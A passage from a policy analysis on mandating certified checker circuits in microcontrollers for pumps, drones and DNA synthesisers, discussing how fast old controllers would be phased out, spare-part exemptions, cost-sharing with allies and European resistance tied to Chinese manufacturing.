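If a requirement for all new pumps began in 2032, a third of the old ones would still be running without a checker in 2052. Waivers would add to that number, because every uncertified pump bought under one would run for 30 years.

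The speed at which old controllers disappear depends heavily on how the rules treat spare parts. Suppose a pump lasts 30 years but its control board needs replacing every 15. If the owner had to fit a certified board at each replacement, only a third of the old controllers would remain after ten years, and none after 15. The FAR Council's proposed exemption would let an agency keep buying the old board. Certified boards for old pumps would cost more to develop, but a safety agency would phase out the old controllers much faster by requiring them than by waiting for the pumps to wear out.

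The table is least reassuring for terrorism because an attacker could store an old model of small drone or buy one second-hand, even though small drones wear out quickly on average.

### Rules shared with allies

Coordinating the rules with allies would help most by spreading the redesign cost over more chips. In the earlier example, a maker that sold 5 million controllers in the United States lost money on certification. If allied countries applied the same tariff and waiver and bought another 20 million, the redesign would cost 20 cents per chip. Even after paying ten cents for the added circuit, the maker would come out 20 cents ahead per chip. This works only if the allies accept the same certificate, since separate tests would raise the fixed cost again.

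The Semiconductor Industry Association recommends that like-minded governments coordinate their purchasing rules. But direct sales to governments make up only 0.9 per cent of chip sales worldwide, so joint purchasing alone would have limited effect. A shared standard for products sold to anyone would cover far more of the market, including chips inside finished goods.

A proof-checking requirement might also arrive in time to influence the main suppliers of microcontrollers. Rhodium Group found in 2024 that China still relied largely on foreign companies for the microcontrollers in its cars, and that American, European and Japanese companies were strong competitors in microcontrollers generally. Their governments could therefore set a standard for many of the most important controllers. That advantage may shrink, because Chinese capacity is growing fastest at 20 to 40 nanometres, a popular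 range for microcontrollers.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes binding agreements with close partners as a better answer to Chinese overcapacity than American tariffs alone. It argues that tariffs can protect companies in the American market, but that those companies still face cheap Chinese goods when they export. A proof-checking rule would have the same weakness, since a manufacturer that paid for the circuit would compete abroad with one that hadn't.

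Getting allies to agree would be difficult. Rhodium Group reports that the Netherlands and Germany resist further American chip controls, partly because European companies earn money in China. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics has a joint venture there, and in 2023 Bosch signed a $1 billion contract to develop power modules in Suzhou. USTR's November proposal adds to the difficulty because it would put new duties on allies too.

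A function requirement could be easier for Europeans to accept than another ban on Chinese suppliers. A German company could keep making its microcontrollers in Shanghai as long as they contained an approved checker, and Chinese companies could sell in Europe on the same terms. Washington might object because the arrangement would not reduce dependence on Chinese factories. Countries outside the agreement could still buy unchecked controllers from China for about a dollar each and fit them to drones or DNA synthesisers.
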